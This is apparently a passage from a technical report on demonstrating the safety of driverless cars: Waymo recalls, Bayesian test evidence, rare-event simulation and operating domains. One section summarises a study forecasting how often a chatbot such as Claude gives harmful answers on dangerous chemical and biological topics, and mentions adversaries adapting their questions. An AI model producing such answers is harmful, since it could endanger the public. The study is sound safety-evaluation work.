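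### Waymo and the school buses

A software update can introduce a fault that earlier mileage could not have revealed, as happened with Waymo's cars and school buses. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025. The following month, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting the behavior of other road users. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that a car running this software could stop for a school bus, wrongly determine that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on. The feature for making way was older, but the fault appeared only with the new prediction method.

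Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in December that the updates had made the cars better than human drivers in this area.

The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that in November 2026 NHTSA opened a review, covering 2,895 vehicles, of whether Waymo's correction had worked. NHTSA said it opened the review because most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said the correction was complete.

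That majority doesn't show that the correction was useless. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months. The period since the correction is much longer, so it could contain more incidents even at a lower rate. Some of the later incidents may also have other causes. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigators, describes a later incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus, as did five human drivers.

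Waymo replies that it has received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging but incomplete evidence, because a car can pass a bus without being cited, as happened in the first known incident, in September 2025.

The case shows why an assessor using CBI should be cautious about φ. Engineers who correct a known fault may be almost certain that the new version is no worse than the faulty one, but this is a low standard and does not justify claiming that the cars are better than human drivers. The confidence also applies to only one kind of event at a time. The August release made the cars worse around school buses, but there were no collisions, so there is no sign that it raised their injury rate.

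### When the tests are correlated

The calculations so far treat every mile as an independent trial. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) drops that assumption. Its model has a second unknown, the chance that a failure follows another failure. The tests are independent if this chance equals the overall failure rate. If it is higher, failures cluster, and long failure-free stretches become more likely. The assessor states a degree of doubt about independence, and CBI again finds the least favourable prior.

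Even a small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly weaken the conclusion drawn from them. In one example, a system with a target of one failure in 100,000 passes 100,000 tests in a row. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, they can be 99% confident that the failure probability is below 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. If they instead assign a prior probability of 0.35% to the tests being positively correlated, that limit rises to 0.1, which is about 2,000 times weaker.

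In the extreme case behind this result, the tests either all pass or all fail. A system with a failure probability of 10% would then have a 90% chance of passing every test, however many were run. This could happen if the test inputs were all easy, or if the software that marks the results missed errors. More tests of the same kind cannot reveal either problem.

A long run of successful tests can reduce confidence in a system. A system that fails once in 100,000 independent demands has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing a million of them. After a million successes, a faulty test may therefore be a more plausible explanation than a good system. This loss of confidence doesn't occur if the software could be entirely free of faults, because a perfect system would also pass every test. Engineers may be able to argue for this possibility in a simple reactor protection system, but Salako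 and Zhao rule it out for an autonomous car's driving software.

A few failures can help because they show that the tests can detect failures. If many successes follow, the assessor's confidence can approach certainty, although each failure greatly increases the number of tests required. Confidence cannot recover if the assessor's initial confidence in the system was too weak relative to the doubt that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao therefore advise assessors to check before testing whether any result could support the claim. Their companion paper on a nuclear protection system, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), also found that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic.

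### Logs that don't record the type of failure

A safety monitor in a car can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm. Many logs record only that it failed. Salako and Muhammad compare what an assessor can conclude from these logs and from logs that distinguish the two types of failure.

If no failures occur, a log that records failure types supports exactly the same claim as one that doesn't. After one failure, the results can differ greatly. In one example, an assessor is 90% confident that the monitor errs on no more than 1.09 in ten billion decisions. The monitor then makes about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions, followed by a wrong one. To regain 95% confidence in the original limit, the assessor needs about 10¹³ further correct decisions if the log gives the type of failure, whereas the calculation requires about a thousandth as many if it doesn't.

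The less informative log gives the more favourable answer because it omits the type of failure. Suppose the failure was a missed danger. An assessor who knows this can consider a monitor that meets its overall goal but whose errors are nearly all false alarms. Such a monitor would very rarely miss a danger, so the failure is strong evidence that the real monitor is worse. An assessor who knows only the total number of failures cannot make this argument.

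The 10¹³ figure assumes that each type of failure has a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁵. If the assessor can justify a lower bound only on their combined probability, the worst case includes a good monitor that never misses a danger. One missed danger then reduces the confidence to zero, and no number of later successes restores it.

These numbers come from an artificial example that Salako and Muhammad did not calibrate to any real car, and a monitor would take a very long time to make 10¹³ decisions. The lesson for record-keeping still applies in practice. If an existing log omits the types of two failures, for example, they propose that the assessor calculate the confidence for two missed dangers, for two false alarms and for one of each, and report the lowest.

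If the monitor lets the car continue, later sensor data can show whether that was safe. Recording the type is harder when the monitor makes the car brake, because engineers have to reconstruct in a simulation what would have happened otherwise.

### Where the prior confidence comes from

Critics can object that CBI only shifts the difficulty from testing the car to justifying the prior confidence in it. The figure of 69 million miles assumes 90% confidence, before testing, that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver in terms of fatal crashes, and road testing alone could not establish that in any reasonable time. If the company persuades its assessor to accept 95% prior confidence, it needs no test miles.

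Zhao and colleagues reply that the confidence must come from other evidence. The assessor could find out what share of earlier systems that passed similar checks later proved free of dangerous faults. Simulated driving without failures and a simple backup channel built without machine learning could add further support. They also argue that a company needs considerable confidence in its car before putting it on public roads, so it should be able to say where that confidence comes from. But they concede that finding support strong enough for the safety levels now wanted "requires investigation".

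Salako and Muhammad add that risk analysts have formal methods for turning expert judgement into probabilities, and that NUREG-1150, the successor to the Reactor Safety Study, used them. These methods are meant to make judgements more transparent and less biased, not to find a single correct number. If several values remain defensible, the assessor should repeat the calculation with each. For an assessor who could defend any prior from 50% to 90%, the requirement would range from 273 million miles down to 69 million. A cautious regulator would use the larger figure, so the prior would barely reduce the required mileage below the zero-failure bound.

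The required mileage depends mostly on the 90% confidence that the car meets its engineering goal, and much less on the goal itself. With a goal of being ten times safer than human drivers, showing that the car is at least as safe as they are takes 76 million miles instead of 69 million. With a goal of being twice as safe, it takes 137 million, half the zero-failure requirement. For driverless cars, the 90% is also the assumption with the weakest support, because few earlier systems are similar enough to provide a track record, and none has driven far enough to establish its fatality rate.

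The method is easier to defend when the reliability target is modest. Zhao and colleagues consider vehicles for farms or industrial sites that are allowed one failure per 1,000 miles and are designed to achieve one per 10,000. If an assessor is already 90% confident that a vehicle meets the design goal, about 830 miles without a failure are enough to show that it meets the limit, compared with 3,000 under the zero-failure bound. An assessor who distrusts the prior can require the other 2,170 failure-free miles.

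## Estimating rare failures by simulation and extrapolation

Road tests are slow because dangerous situations are rare in them. In a simulator, engineers can make these situations as common as they like without putting anyone at risk. To get a failure rate for ordinary driving, they then have to correct for how much more common they made them. Extrapolation instead uses the worst results from a modest number of ordinary tests to predict still rarer ones.

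### Finding a failure and measuring how often it occurs

*Falsification* is a search for any input that makes a system fail, while *estimation* measures how often the system would fail on inputs from its operational profile. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly et al., 2020) treats it as trivial to show that failures exist for a system in an open setting such as city traffic. An oncoming car can always swerve across the road too late for anyone to avoid it. Engineers therefore learn little from a simulated crash unless they know how likely it is.

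Adaptive stress testing is a form of falsification that favours likely failures. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, controls the random events in the simulation, such as gusts of wind or the movements of other road users. The reward is higher when the algorithm chooses more probable events. If the run ends without an accident, the algorithm receives a penalty proportional to how far the run was from an accident.

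In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) tried this on a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. They counted a failure whenever two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The algorithm searched 100 encounters, with 2,000 iterations for each, and found a near collision in 18. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulated pilots took to respond to the first warning, and one pilot then began to climb from below the other.

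The algorithm was choosing the pilots' manoeuvres in order to cause collisions, so the 18% is not a collision rate. Over about six million simulated encounters from the same model of American air traffic, a later version of ACAS X had a near collision in 0.017%, roughly a thousandth as often. The two versions differ, but most of the gap is due to the algorithm's choice of manoeuvres. The other 82 searches don't prove those encounters safe, because the algorithm may have missed a possible collision.

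Adaptive stress testing also gives each failure a likelihood, but this is useful only for ranking the failures. One of the near collisions had a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, which describes a single exact sequence of manoeuvres. To get a rate, the team would have had to integrate that density over every sequence that leads to a near collision.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling simulates failures more often than they would naturally occur, then corrects the estimate for the difference. Suppose a single disturbance, such as a gust of wind, follows the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and the system fails whenever the disturbance exceeds 5. The probability of failure is then 2.9 × 10⁻⁷.

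With plain sampling, testers draw disturbances from this distribution and count the failures, which occur on average once in 3.5 million runs. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) gives the number of runs needed for a relative error ε as about 1/(pε²), where p is the failure probability. A 10% error therefore requires about 350 million runs.

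Importance sampling has four steps:

1. Choose a *proposal*, a distribution that produces failures often. Here it could be a normal distribution with a mean of 5 and the same standard deviation, so that half the draws exceed 5.
2. Draw a disturbance x from the proposal and run the simulation.
3. If the system fails, record a weight equal to the probability density of x under the original distribution divided by its density under the proposal. In this example, the weight is e^(12.5 − 5x). If the system doesn't fail, record zero.
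4. Average the recorded numbers over all runs.

Four invented draws show how this works.

| Disturbance | Result | Recorded number |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | safe | 0 |
| 5.3 | failure | 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 4.7 | safe | 0 |
| 5.9 | failure | 0.4 × 10⁻⁷ |

The proposal produces disturbances near 5.3 about 1.2 million times as often as the original distribution, so each counts as only about 1/1,200,000 of a failure. The average of the four numbers is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷, already close to the true value. A 10% relative error takes about 570 runs, compared with 350 million for plain sampling.

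A proposal that causes more failures can be less efficient. With a mean of 8, nearly every run would fail, but testers would need about 46,000 runs for the same precision. Most draws would be extreme disturbances that hardly ever occur in reality, and too few would fall near 5, where most real failures lie.

### When the proposal misses a kind of failure

Suppose the system also fails, unknown to the testers, when the disturbance falls below −4. The true failure probability is then 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, about 110 times higher. A proposal centred on 5 produces a disturbance below −4 less than once in 10¹⁸ runs. The testers would still report 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ with an error of about 10%, because they calculate both figures from draws that almost never include a disturbance below −4.

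The estimate is still mathematically unbiased. A draw below −4 would have a weight large enough to restore the correct average over infinitely many repetitions, but no real test would run long enough to produce one.

Reserving some runs for plain sampling partly fixes this. Here, 100,000 plain runs would produce about three failures below −4 and expose the mistake. But if the overlooked failures were as rare as those above 5, the plain runs would probably miss them too.

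### Two ways to find rare failures automatically

In the example, the testers know that large disturbances cause failures. But a driving simulation may have hundreds of variables, and nobody knows in advance which combinations are dangerous. Both methods below need a score for how close each run came to failure, such as the shortest time to collision.

The *cross-entropy method* improves the proposal in rounds. In each round, testers draw runs from the current proposal, select the most dangerous (say the top 10%) and fit a new proposal to them. The fit uses the same weights as before, so that more likely disturbances count more. If the first proposal in the example is the original distribution, with a mean of 0, successive rounds would move the mean to about 1.8, 3.3, 4.8 and 5.2. Testers then estimate the failure probability by importance sampling from the last proposal.

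*Multilevel splitting* instead breaks one rare event into a series of fairly common ones:

1. Run a batch of ordinary simulations and find the level that 10% of them exceed. In the example, it is a disturbance of about 1.28.
2. Discard the other 90%, copy the survivors until the batch is full again, and vary each copy at random without letting it fall back below the level.
3. Find the level that 10% of the new batch exceed, and repeat until the level would be past the point of failure.

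The next levels are about 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75. Of the runs above 4.75, 29% also exceed 5, so the failure probability is 0.1⁶ × 0.29, or 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. If all the copies were independent, a 10% error would take about 40,000 runs in total. In practice, copies of the same survivor resemble each other, so the method needs more. This is far more than importance sampling needs with a good proposal, but nobody has to guess where the failures are.

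Both methods can still miss failures. If a fault does not affect the score until the system fails, the selected runs may lead the search away from it.

### Tests on driving systems and other machines

O'Kelly and colleagues used the cross-entropy method on a simulated two-kilometre stretch of an American motorway, where a self-driving car shared the road with five others. They trained neural networks to imitate drivers recorded on that road. They defined the dangerous event as a very short time to collision. The method came to favour scenarios in which other cars boxed in the self-driving car and the cars behind it drove about 20% faster.

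Sampling from the proposal produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling, but the gain in precision was smaller. At the strictest threshold for the car without a vision system, 100,000 runs gave an estimate of 19.8 in a million with a standard error of 8.9. The same number of plain runs gave 20 with a standard error of 14.1. This comparison leaves out the 500,000 runs the team used to find the proposal. If they had used all 600,000 runs for plain sampling, the standard error would have been about 4.5. The search may still have been worthwhile, because it supplied many examples of dangerous situations and ranked them by likelihood.

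Sinha and colleagues then developed neural bridge sampling, which resembles splitting but replaces its hard levels with gradual ones and uses the slope of the safety score to find more dangerous inputs. They gave each method the same number of simulator runs and repeated each test ten times. The table gives the typical relative error, calculated from their results.

| System | Failure probability | Plain sampling | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
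|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket landing in wind | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Small car climbing a hill | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Learned racing driver | about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 35% |

Splitting did worse than plain sampling in the hill test, where the dangerous inputs formed a thin, irregular region that the copies had trouble exploring. The car's controller had been formally verified, but only for starts from a standstill, so the proof did not apply when the car had even a tiny random starting speed. In the racing test, two learned drivers had nearly the same average score, but one failed badly about 2.6 times as often as the other.

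The largest reported gain for cars comes from *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023). They trained the simulated cars around the tested car to drive normally most of the time and make a dangerous manoeuvre at selected moments. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at a related task because nearly all its data came from moments without danger. Training succeeded after they discarded those moments, which made up 99.3% of the time steps.

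On a two-lane motorway, each test covered 400 metres. The car crashed in 0.32% of the tests, about 20,000 times the rate in simulated normal traffic (1.58 × 10⁻⁷). After reweighting, the two crash rates agreed within the precision of the test. Estimating the rate to within 30% took about 91,000 tests instead of 190 million. The team also drove a real car among virtual cars on two test tracks, and reported speed-ups of 1,000 to 100,000 times across their experiments.

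One variant of the training caused more and more crashes but underestimated the crash rate. A developer who judged the variants by their number of crashes would have chosen one with a worse estimate. Feng and colleagues also used the approach for falsification, training the surrounding cars to make the tested car crash as often as possible. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites their work as evidence that learning-based methods can expose failures.

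### What a simulated failure rate applies to

All these estimates apply only to the simulated world and the distribution of scenarios that the testers assumed. The probability of a rare failure is especially sensitive to that distribution. If the disturbance in the earlier example had a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1, the failure probability would be 2.7 × 10⁻⁶, almost ten times higher. More simulator runs would reduce the sampling error but not the error from assuming the wrong distribution.

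ACAS X's near-collision rate also depended on which simulated encounters the testers used. The same version had a near collision in 0.017% of encounters in one set, 0.036% in another and 1.9% in a third. Lee and colleagues' own simulator assumed noise-free sensors and pilots who always obeyed after a fixed delay, so it could not reveal failures caused by a bad sensor reading or by a pilot who responded later.

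O'Kelly and colleagues concede that their failure probability is meaningful only if the traffic model is good. Their recordings show how people drive around other people, but not how they react to a self-driving car. Sinha and colleagues assume the distribution is known, and warn that a mismatch with reality could make people overconfident in the system. When Feng and colleagues call their method "unbiased", they mean that on average it gives the same result as their simulation of normal traffic.

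Simulating many miles doesn't remove this problem. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (2021) mentions that Waymo had reported more than 15 billion miles of virtual testing. That is more than 50 times the distance its driverless cars had covered on roads by mid-2026, but the virtual miles are evidence about Waymo's cars only to the extent that its simulator is accurate. In August 2026, Salako and Muhammad still listed validated simulators among the typical requirements of these accelerated methods.

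### Checking a simulator against the road

One way to check a simulator is to compare its failure rate with the rate on real roads. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) give a hypothetical example in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*. A car has 17 near misses in 500 real situations (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They accept the simulator if they can be 95% confident that the real and simulated rates differ by less than two percentage points.

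The observed difference is 1.15 points, with a standard error of 0.88. The calculated confidence is 83%, so the simulator fails. More simulated runs raise the confidence to 91%, which is still too low. The developers then improve the simulator and get 58 near misses in 2,000 runs, a rate of 2.9%. The confidence is now just over 95%.

They can now run 50,000 simulations and estimate that the simulated rate is between 2.7% and 3.0%. The real rate is much less certain. If the two rates may differ by up to two percentage points, the real one could be from below 1% to almost 5%.

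The check is nearly useless for rare events. If a car crashes once in a million situations, a sample of 500 real situations will almost certainly contain no crash. A simulator in which cars never crash would agree perfectly with that sample. Zhao and colleagues therefore also want evidence about the simulator's physics and how well it was developed. They add that equal failure rates may come from very different failures.

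### Scenario-based testing

Car developers often organise simulations as scenario-based tests. They define a type of situation, such as another car cutting in, with ranges for speed, distance and weather, and then choose specific values to test. This avoids spending most of the testing time on uneventful driving.

Zhao and colleagues argue that current practice lacks a justified rule for when to stop testing and an estimate of the risk that remains, both of which a safety argument needs. Some teams stop when they have covered every category of scenario, but coverage depends on where they divide continuous quantities such as speed. Full coverage also doesn't mean a low failure rate, because a category may contain a fault that the chosen examples didn't trigger.

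Finding more faults does not always make a car much safer. In a study of large IBM software systems, E. Adams found that over 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation. Correcting many such faults may reduce risk less than correcting one that causes a failure every five years.

Zhao and colleagues compare scenario-based tests with random samples of normal driving. In an invented example that uses their formulas, a team divides driving into 100 categories and has time for 10,000 tests. One category contains a fault that causes a failure in 1% of its situations, and the developers remove the fault completely if they see it. "Risk left" is the expected failure probability per situation after testing.

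| Category's share of driving | Random tests: chance of finding the fault | Random tests: risk left | 100 tests per category: chance of finding the fault | 100 tests per category: risk left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 63% | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10% | 99.995% | 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 63% | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ |

Equal testing is better for the rare category but far worse for the common one. The second row makes random testing look somewhat better than it is, because few developers would miss a fault that causes one failure in every 1,000 normal situations. The row still supports Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that neither approach is always better.

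Scenario-based tests can still produce a failure rate if testers weight each category by its share of normal driving, as Dong and colleagues did with their cells. Within a category, they can use importance sampling to concentrate on dangerous values. The shares are hard to estimate and change with new roads and roadworks. But if testers knew the shares, they could stop testing once the remaining risk was low enough.

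### Extrapolating from the worst results

When testers have no usable simulator, or can't steer it towards failures, they may still be able to score each ordinary test by how close it came to a failure and extrapolate from the highest scores. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this for chatbots, which receive far more questions in use than anyone can test beforehand.

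A chatbot's answers vary at random, so even a question it normally refuses to answer has some chance of getting a harmful reply. Jones and colleagues measured this chance for a set of questions and found that its logarithm rose in a regular pattern among the most dangerous ones. They fitted this pattern to the ten highest values.

Suppose the most dangerous question in 100 has a 10⁻⁶ chance of getting a harmful answer, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase in the number of questions also shrinks the exponent by a third.

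| Questions | Exponent | Chance of a harmful answer to the worst question |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | −4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | 1.7% |

A developer who had tested only 1,000 questions could use the forecasts in the last two rows to decide whether the chatbot was safe enough for 100,000.

The team tested the method on several versions of Anthropic's Claude, using questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, which suggests that some forecasts were wrong by a factor of thousands. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

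These forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of questions, while popular chatbots receive billions a day. They are also sensitive to chance, because they depend on only ten values. Jones and colleagues assumed that questions asked after deployment would come from the same distribution as the test questions, but people trying to get harmful answers may change their questions as they learn what works.

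Extrapolation also fails if the pattern changes beyond the range of the tests. For the normally distributed disturbance, a straight line through the one-in-100 and one-in-1,000 levels on a logarithmic scale would predict a value above 5 about once in 320,000 runs. The true frequency is about a tenth of that, so the extrapolation overestimates the risk. A separate fault can make it underestimate the risk. If one input in 10,000 triggers a software error without any near misses beforehand, a set of 1,000 tests has a 90% chance of missing it, and the ten highest scores would show no sign of it.

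## Setting the limits within which a system may operate

Test results apply only to conditions like those tested. Developers can add more tests, but an operator can also keep the system out of untested conditions. A system's *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions in which its developers declare that it may operate. For a car, the ODD usually specifies locations, road types, speeds, weather, light and the other road users that the car may meet.

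The ODD of an invented driverless shuttle might look like this.

| Condition | Limit | How the operator checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Location | One mapped district | Satellite positioning |
| Roads | Streets with speed limits up to 30 mph, no motorways | Map |
| Speed | Up to 25 mph | Wheel-speed sensor |
| Light | Sunrise to sunset | Clock |
| Weather | Dry or light rain, no fog or snow | Weather reports, cameras |
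| Other road users | Cars, cyclists and pedestrians, no road crews | Lists of planned roadworks, cameras |

The first four checks work without any learned component. The last two rely partly on cameras, and therefore on software that can misread an image.

Regulators may write part of the domain into a permit. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* to the California Public Utilities Commission refers to an expanded domain that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved on 21 November 2025. Before then, Waymo could operate in Northern California only on the San Francisco Peninsula and in San Jose, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. A permit sets the outer limit, and the company may choose a narrower one. When the DMV approved the larger area, Waymo had not announced when it would start driving there.

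### Declared, trained, tested and working

People often confuse the declared domain with three other sets of conditions: those the training data cover, those the tests cover, and those in which the system's risk is tolerable. Developers choose the declared domain and can look up what their training data and tests contained, but nobody knows exactly where the risk stops being tolerable. For the shuttle, any two of these four sets could differ.

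| Gap | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Declared, but missing from the training data | A street market fills a permitted road with stalls | Errors become more likely |
| Declared and in the training data, but not tested | Light rain, because every test drive took place in a dry summer | Nobody knows the failure rate |
| Declared and tested, but not working | Low sun, in which the shuttle misses many pedestrians | The average over all tests may hide the danger |
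| Working, but not declared | Dusk, after the shuttle's permitted hours | Passengers lose a service that would have been safe |
| In the training data, but not declared | Night scenes from a purchased image collection | None, unless someone mistakes the data for evidence of safety |

The low-sun problem is the easiest to avoid because the developers already have the evidence. They could still overlook it if they read only the overall success rate. For the detector that Herd and colleagues tested, that rate hid a weakness in fog.

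The National Academies suggest that developers divide the domain into an exhaustive catalogue of scenarios, specify training data for each and verify the system's performance in each. With such a catalogue, developers would see that nobody had tested the shuttle in light rain. They might still miss the street market, because the catalogue contains only the scenarios they thought of.

### How operators enforce the limits

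A map is the simplest way to enforce these limits. If the route planner's map omits motorways, the planner will never route the shuttle onto one, however badly the shuttle's cameras perform. But a map describes the road as it was when someone last updated it. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) points out that sudden changes to a road can make the map conflict with what the car's sensors detect, and the car then has to interpret displaced cones, temporary barriers and workers' gestures.

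Schedules and weather feeds let an operator keep cars at the depot before conditions deteriorate. These sources are coarse, because a forecast covers a whole district while water may collect under a single bridge. Operators can compensate by setting a cautious threshold, but they will then cancel many trips that would have passed without incident.

A speed cap gives the system more time and makes a collision less severe, without excluding any weather or road user. At a steady deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, a car needs about 32 metres to stop from 40 mph and 12.5 metres from 25 mph. A detector that reliably recognises pedestrians only at short range may therefore be adequate at the lower speed.

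Officials can also impose limits at short notice. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that let local emergency officials tell companies to keep driverless cars out of an area during an incident. Cars already in the area must leave.

If a lorry has just dropped its load on a permitted road, the system can respond only by using onboard sensing, which is the least dependable of the methods.

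### Checking the domain with imperfect sensors

The National Academies consider a driving system intended only for freeways, in daytime and good weather. It could use satellite positioning to check its location, and computer vision to measure the light and look for fog or rain. If the vision component makes mistakes, so will the check on operating conditions, which can then fail in the very conditions it is supposed to protect the system from.

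Suppose a car meets 100,000 pedestrians, 1,000 of them in fog. Without a fog check, its pedestrian detector misses 99 people in clear weather and 100 in fog. The operator adds a check that recognises fog 90% of the time and stops the car from driving in it, so only 100 of the foggy encounters remain. If the detector's misses were spread evenly over the foggy encounters, 10 would be left. But the check and the detector use the same camera, and on an unlit road the image may be too dark to show either the fog or the pedestrian. If half of the misses in fog occur where the check also fails, 50 are left, so the check removes 90% of the foggy encounters but only half of the misses in fog.

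False alarms limit how sensitive the check can be. If it also reports fog in 2% of clear conditions, it prevents 900 encounters in fog and 1,980 in clear weather, more than two-thirds of the total. The National Academies want developers to choose a setting that catches essentially all departures from the domain with an acceptable number of false alarms, which they describe as a challenge.

Developers can train a domain check on examples of all the ways a system could leave its domain. The check's measured error rate is valid only if the test examples represent the departures that will happen in service. The National Academies say this is easier to ensure if independent teams collect the test data. An operator can also add information that does not depend on the car's cameras, such as visibility reports from a weather station.

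New things can appear in the domain even if the check is perfect and every declared condition holds. For example, a new type of vehicle can drive on a permitted road on a clear day. The National Academies therefore say that a system in an open world has to detect novelty, which is a separate statistical problem, and respond to it safely. The system's developers then have to collect examples of the new vehicle, retrain the perception software and change how the system drives near it. They have to repeat this for as long as the system is in use.

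### Waymo and flooded roads

Waymo changed its operating limits several times in 2026, first because of a flood. On 20 April, an empty Waymo taxi came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo explained that the car had detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and driven on. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away but injured no one. The software did not stop the car even though the sensors had detected the danger.

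Waymo narrowed the scope of operation the same day, using weather controls and map changes to exclude times and places with a raised risk of flooding on higher-speed roads. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. Waymo described the new limits as an interim remedy while it developed a final one.

A month later, two Waymo cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta after a rainstorm. According to Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*, the company then suspended service in six cities across Texas, Georgia and Tennessee. The April limits were aimed at higher-speed roads, so they may not have applied if the Atlanta cars were on slower streets. If the cars were on a faster road, Waymo had underestimated the risk of flooding there. Suspending the whole service avoided both problems, but it left passengers without Waymo's taxis even where streets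 stayed dry.

### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Its published comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, so the low crash rate in that comparison was little evidence of safety in this part of its operating domain.

The table shows how Waymo's cars repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes in 2026. The April and May figures come from Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The autumn figures come from Infobae and from Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026), which quotes a later federal filing.

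| Date in 2026 | What happened | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned work zones in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had measures for dealing with closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again and updated the software |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight cars entered closed freeway lanes | Narrowed the permitted scope to reduce exposure to closures |
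| 9 November | Three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed | Stopped freeway service nationwide after California banned it |

The April measures addressed a different problem from the one in May. In Phoenix, the work was planned and the cars entered by closed ramps, so an operator with a list of closures could have removed those ramps from the map. The Bay Area cars were already on the freeway and crossed into the closed lanes from the next lane. Waymo gave two possible causes: the software had failed to recognise the work zone, or it had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. In the second case, the car may have recognised the cones and still entered the closed lanes. If the software can weigh a rule against other goals, it will sometimes break the rule. An absolute rule would also be dangerous, since entering an empty closed lane may be the only way to avoid a crash.

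The 13 entries in April and May happened on only three days. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, so the entries are far from independent. An operator who notices the first entry quickly can mark the lane as closed for the rest of the fleet.

The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles, all of which had new software by 29 June. The update made the cars better at recognising work zones, gave those zones more priority and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June and, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reopened it to the public from 29 July, starting in Phoenix. The eleven entries that autumn show that the update did not solve the problem, but we would need to know how many miles the cars drove on freeways before and after the update to tell whether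 it helped.

Cars breached the limits of 6 November after three days. To keep a car away from closed lanes, an operator has to know where those lanes are. Advance notices may omit a closure or give the wrong hours, and then the only protection left is the car's ability to recognise cones, which was the original weakness. The stated aim of the change, quoted by Wilkins, was to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", so some exposure would remain.

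### The California ban and the November recalls

On 11 November, the DMV barred driverless Waymo cars from every freeway in California. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department called them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department cited three taxis that entered a work zone near Burlingame and a taxi that tried to pass police cars slowing traffic on Interstate 280. It noted that the latest incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and corrective measures. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action.

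The ban excludes far more driving than is needed to avoid the hazard, since most freeway miles have no roadworks. But Waymo can enforce it with a map and satellite positioning, because a car that cannot recognise a closed lane can still detect that it is on a freeway.

Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, the entire driverless fleet. The recall over closed lanes had no finished remedy at the time. Waymo said that none of the autumn entries had caused a collision or injury, but eleven entries are a small sample. Even if they were independent, zero collisions in eleven entries would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a collision risk of up to 24% per entry.

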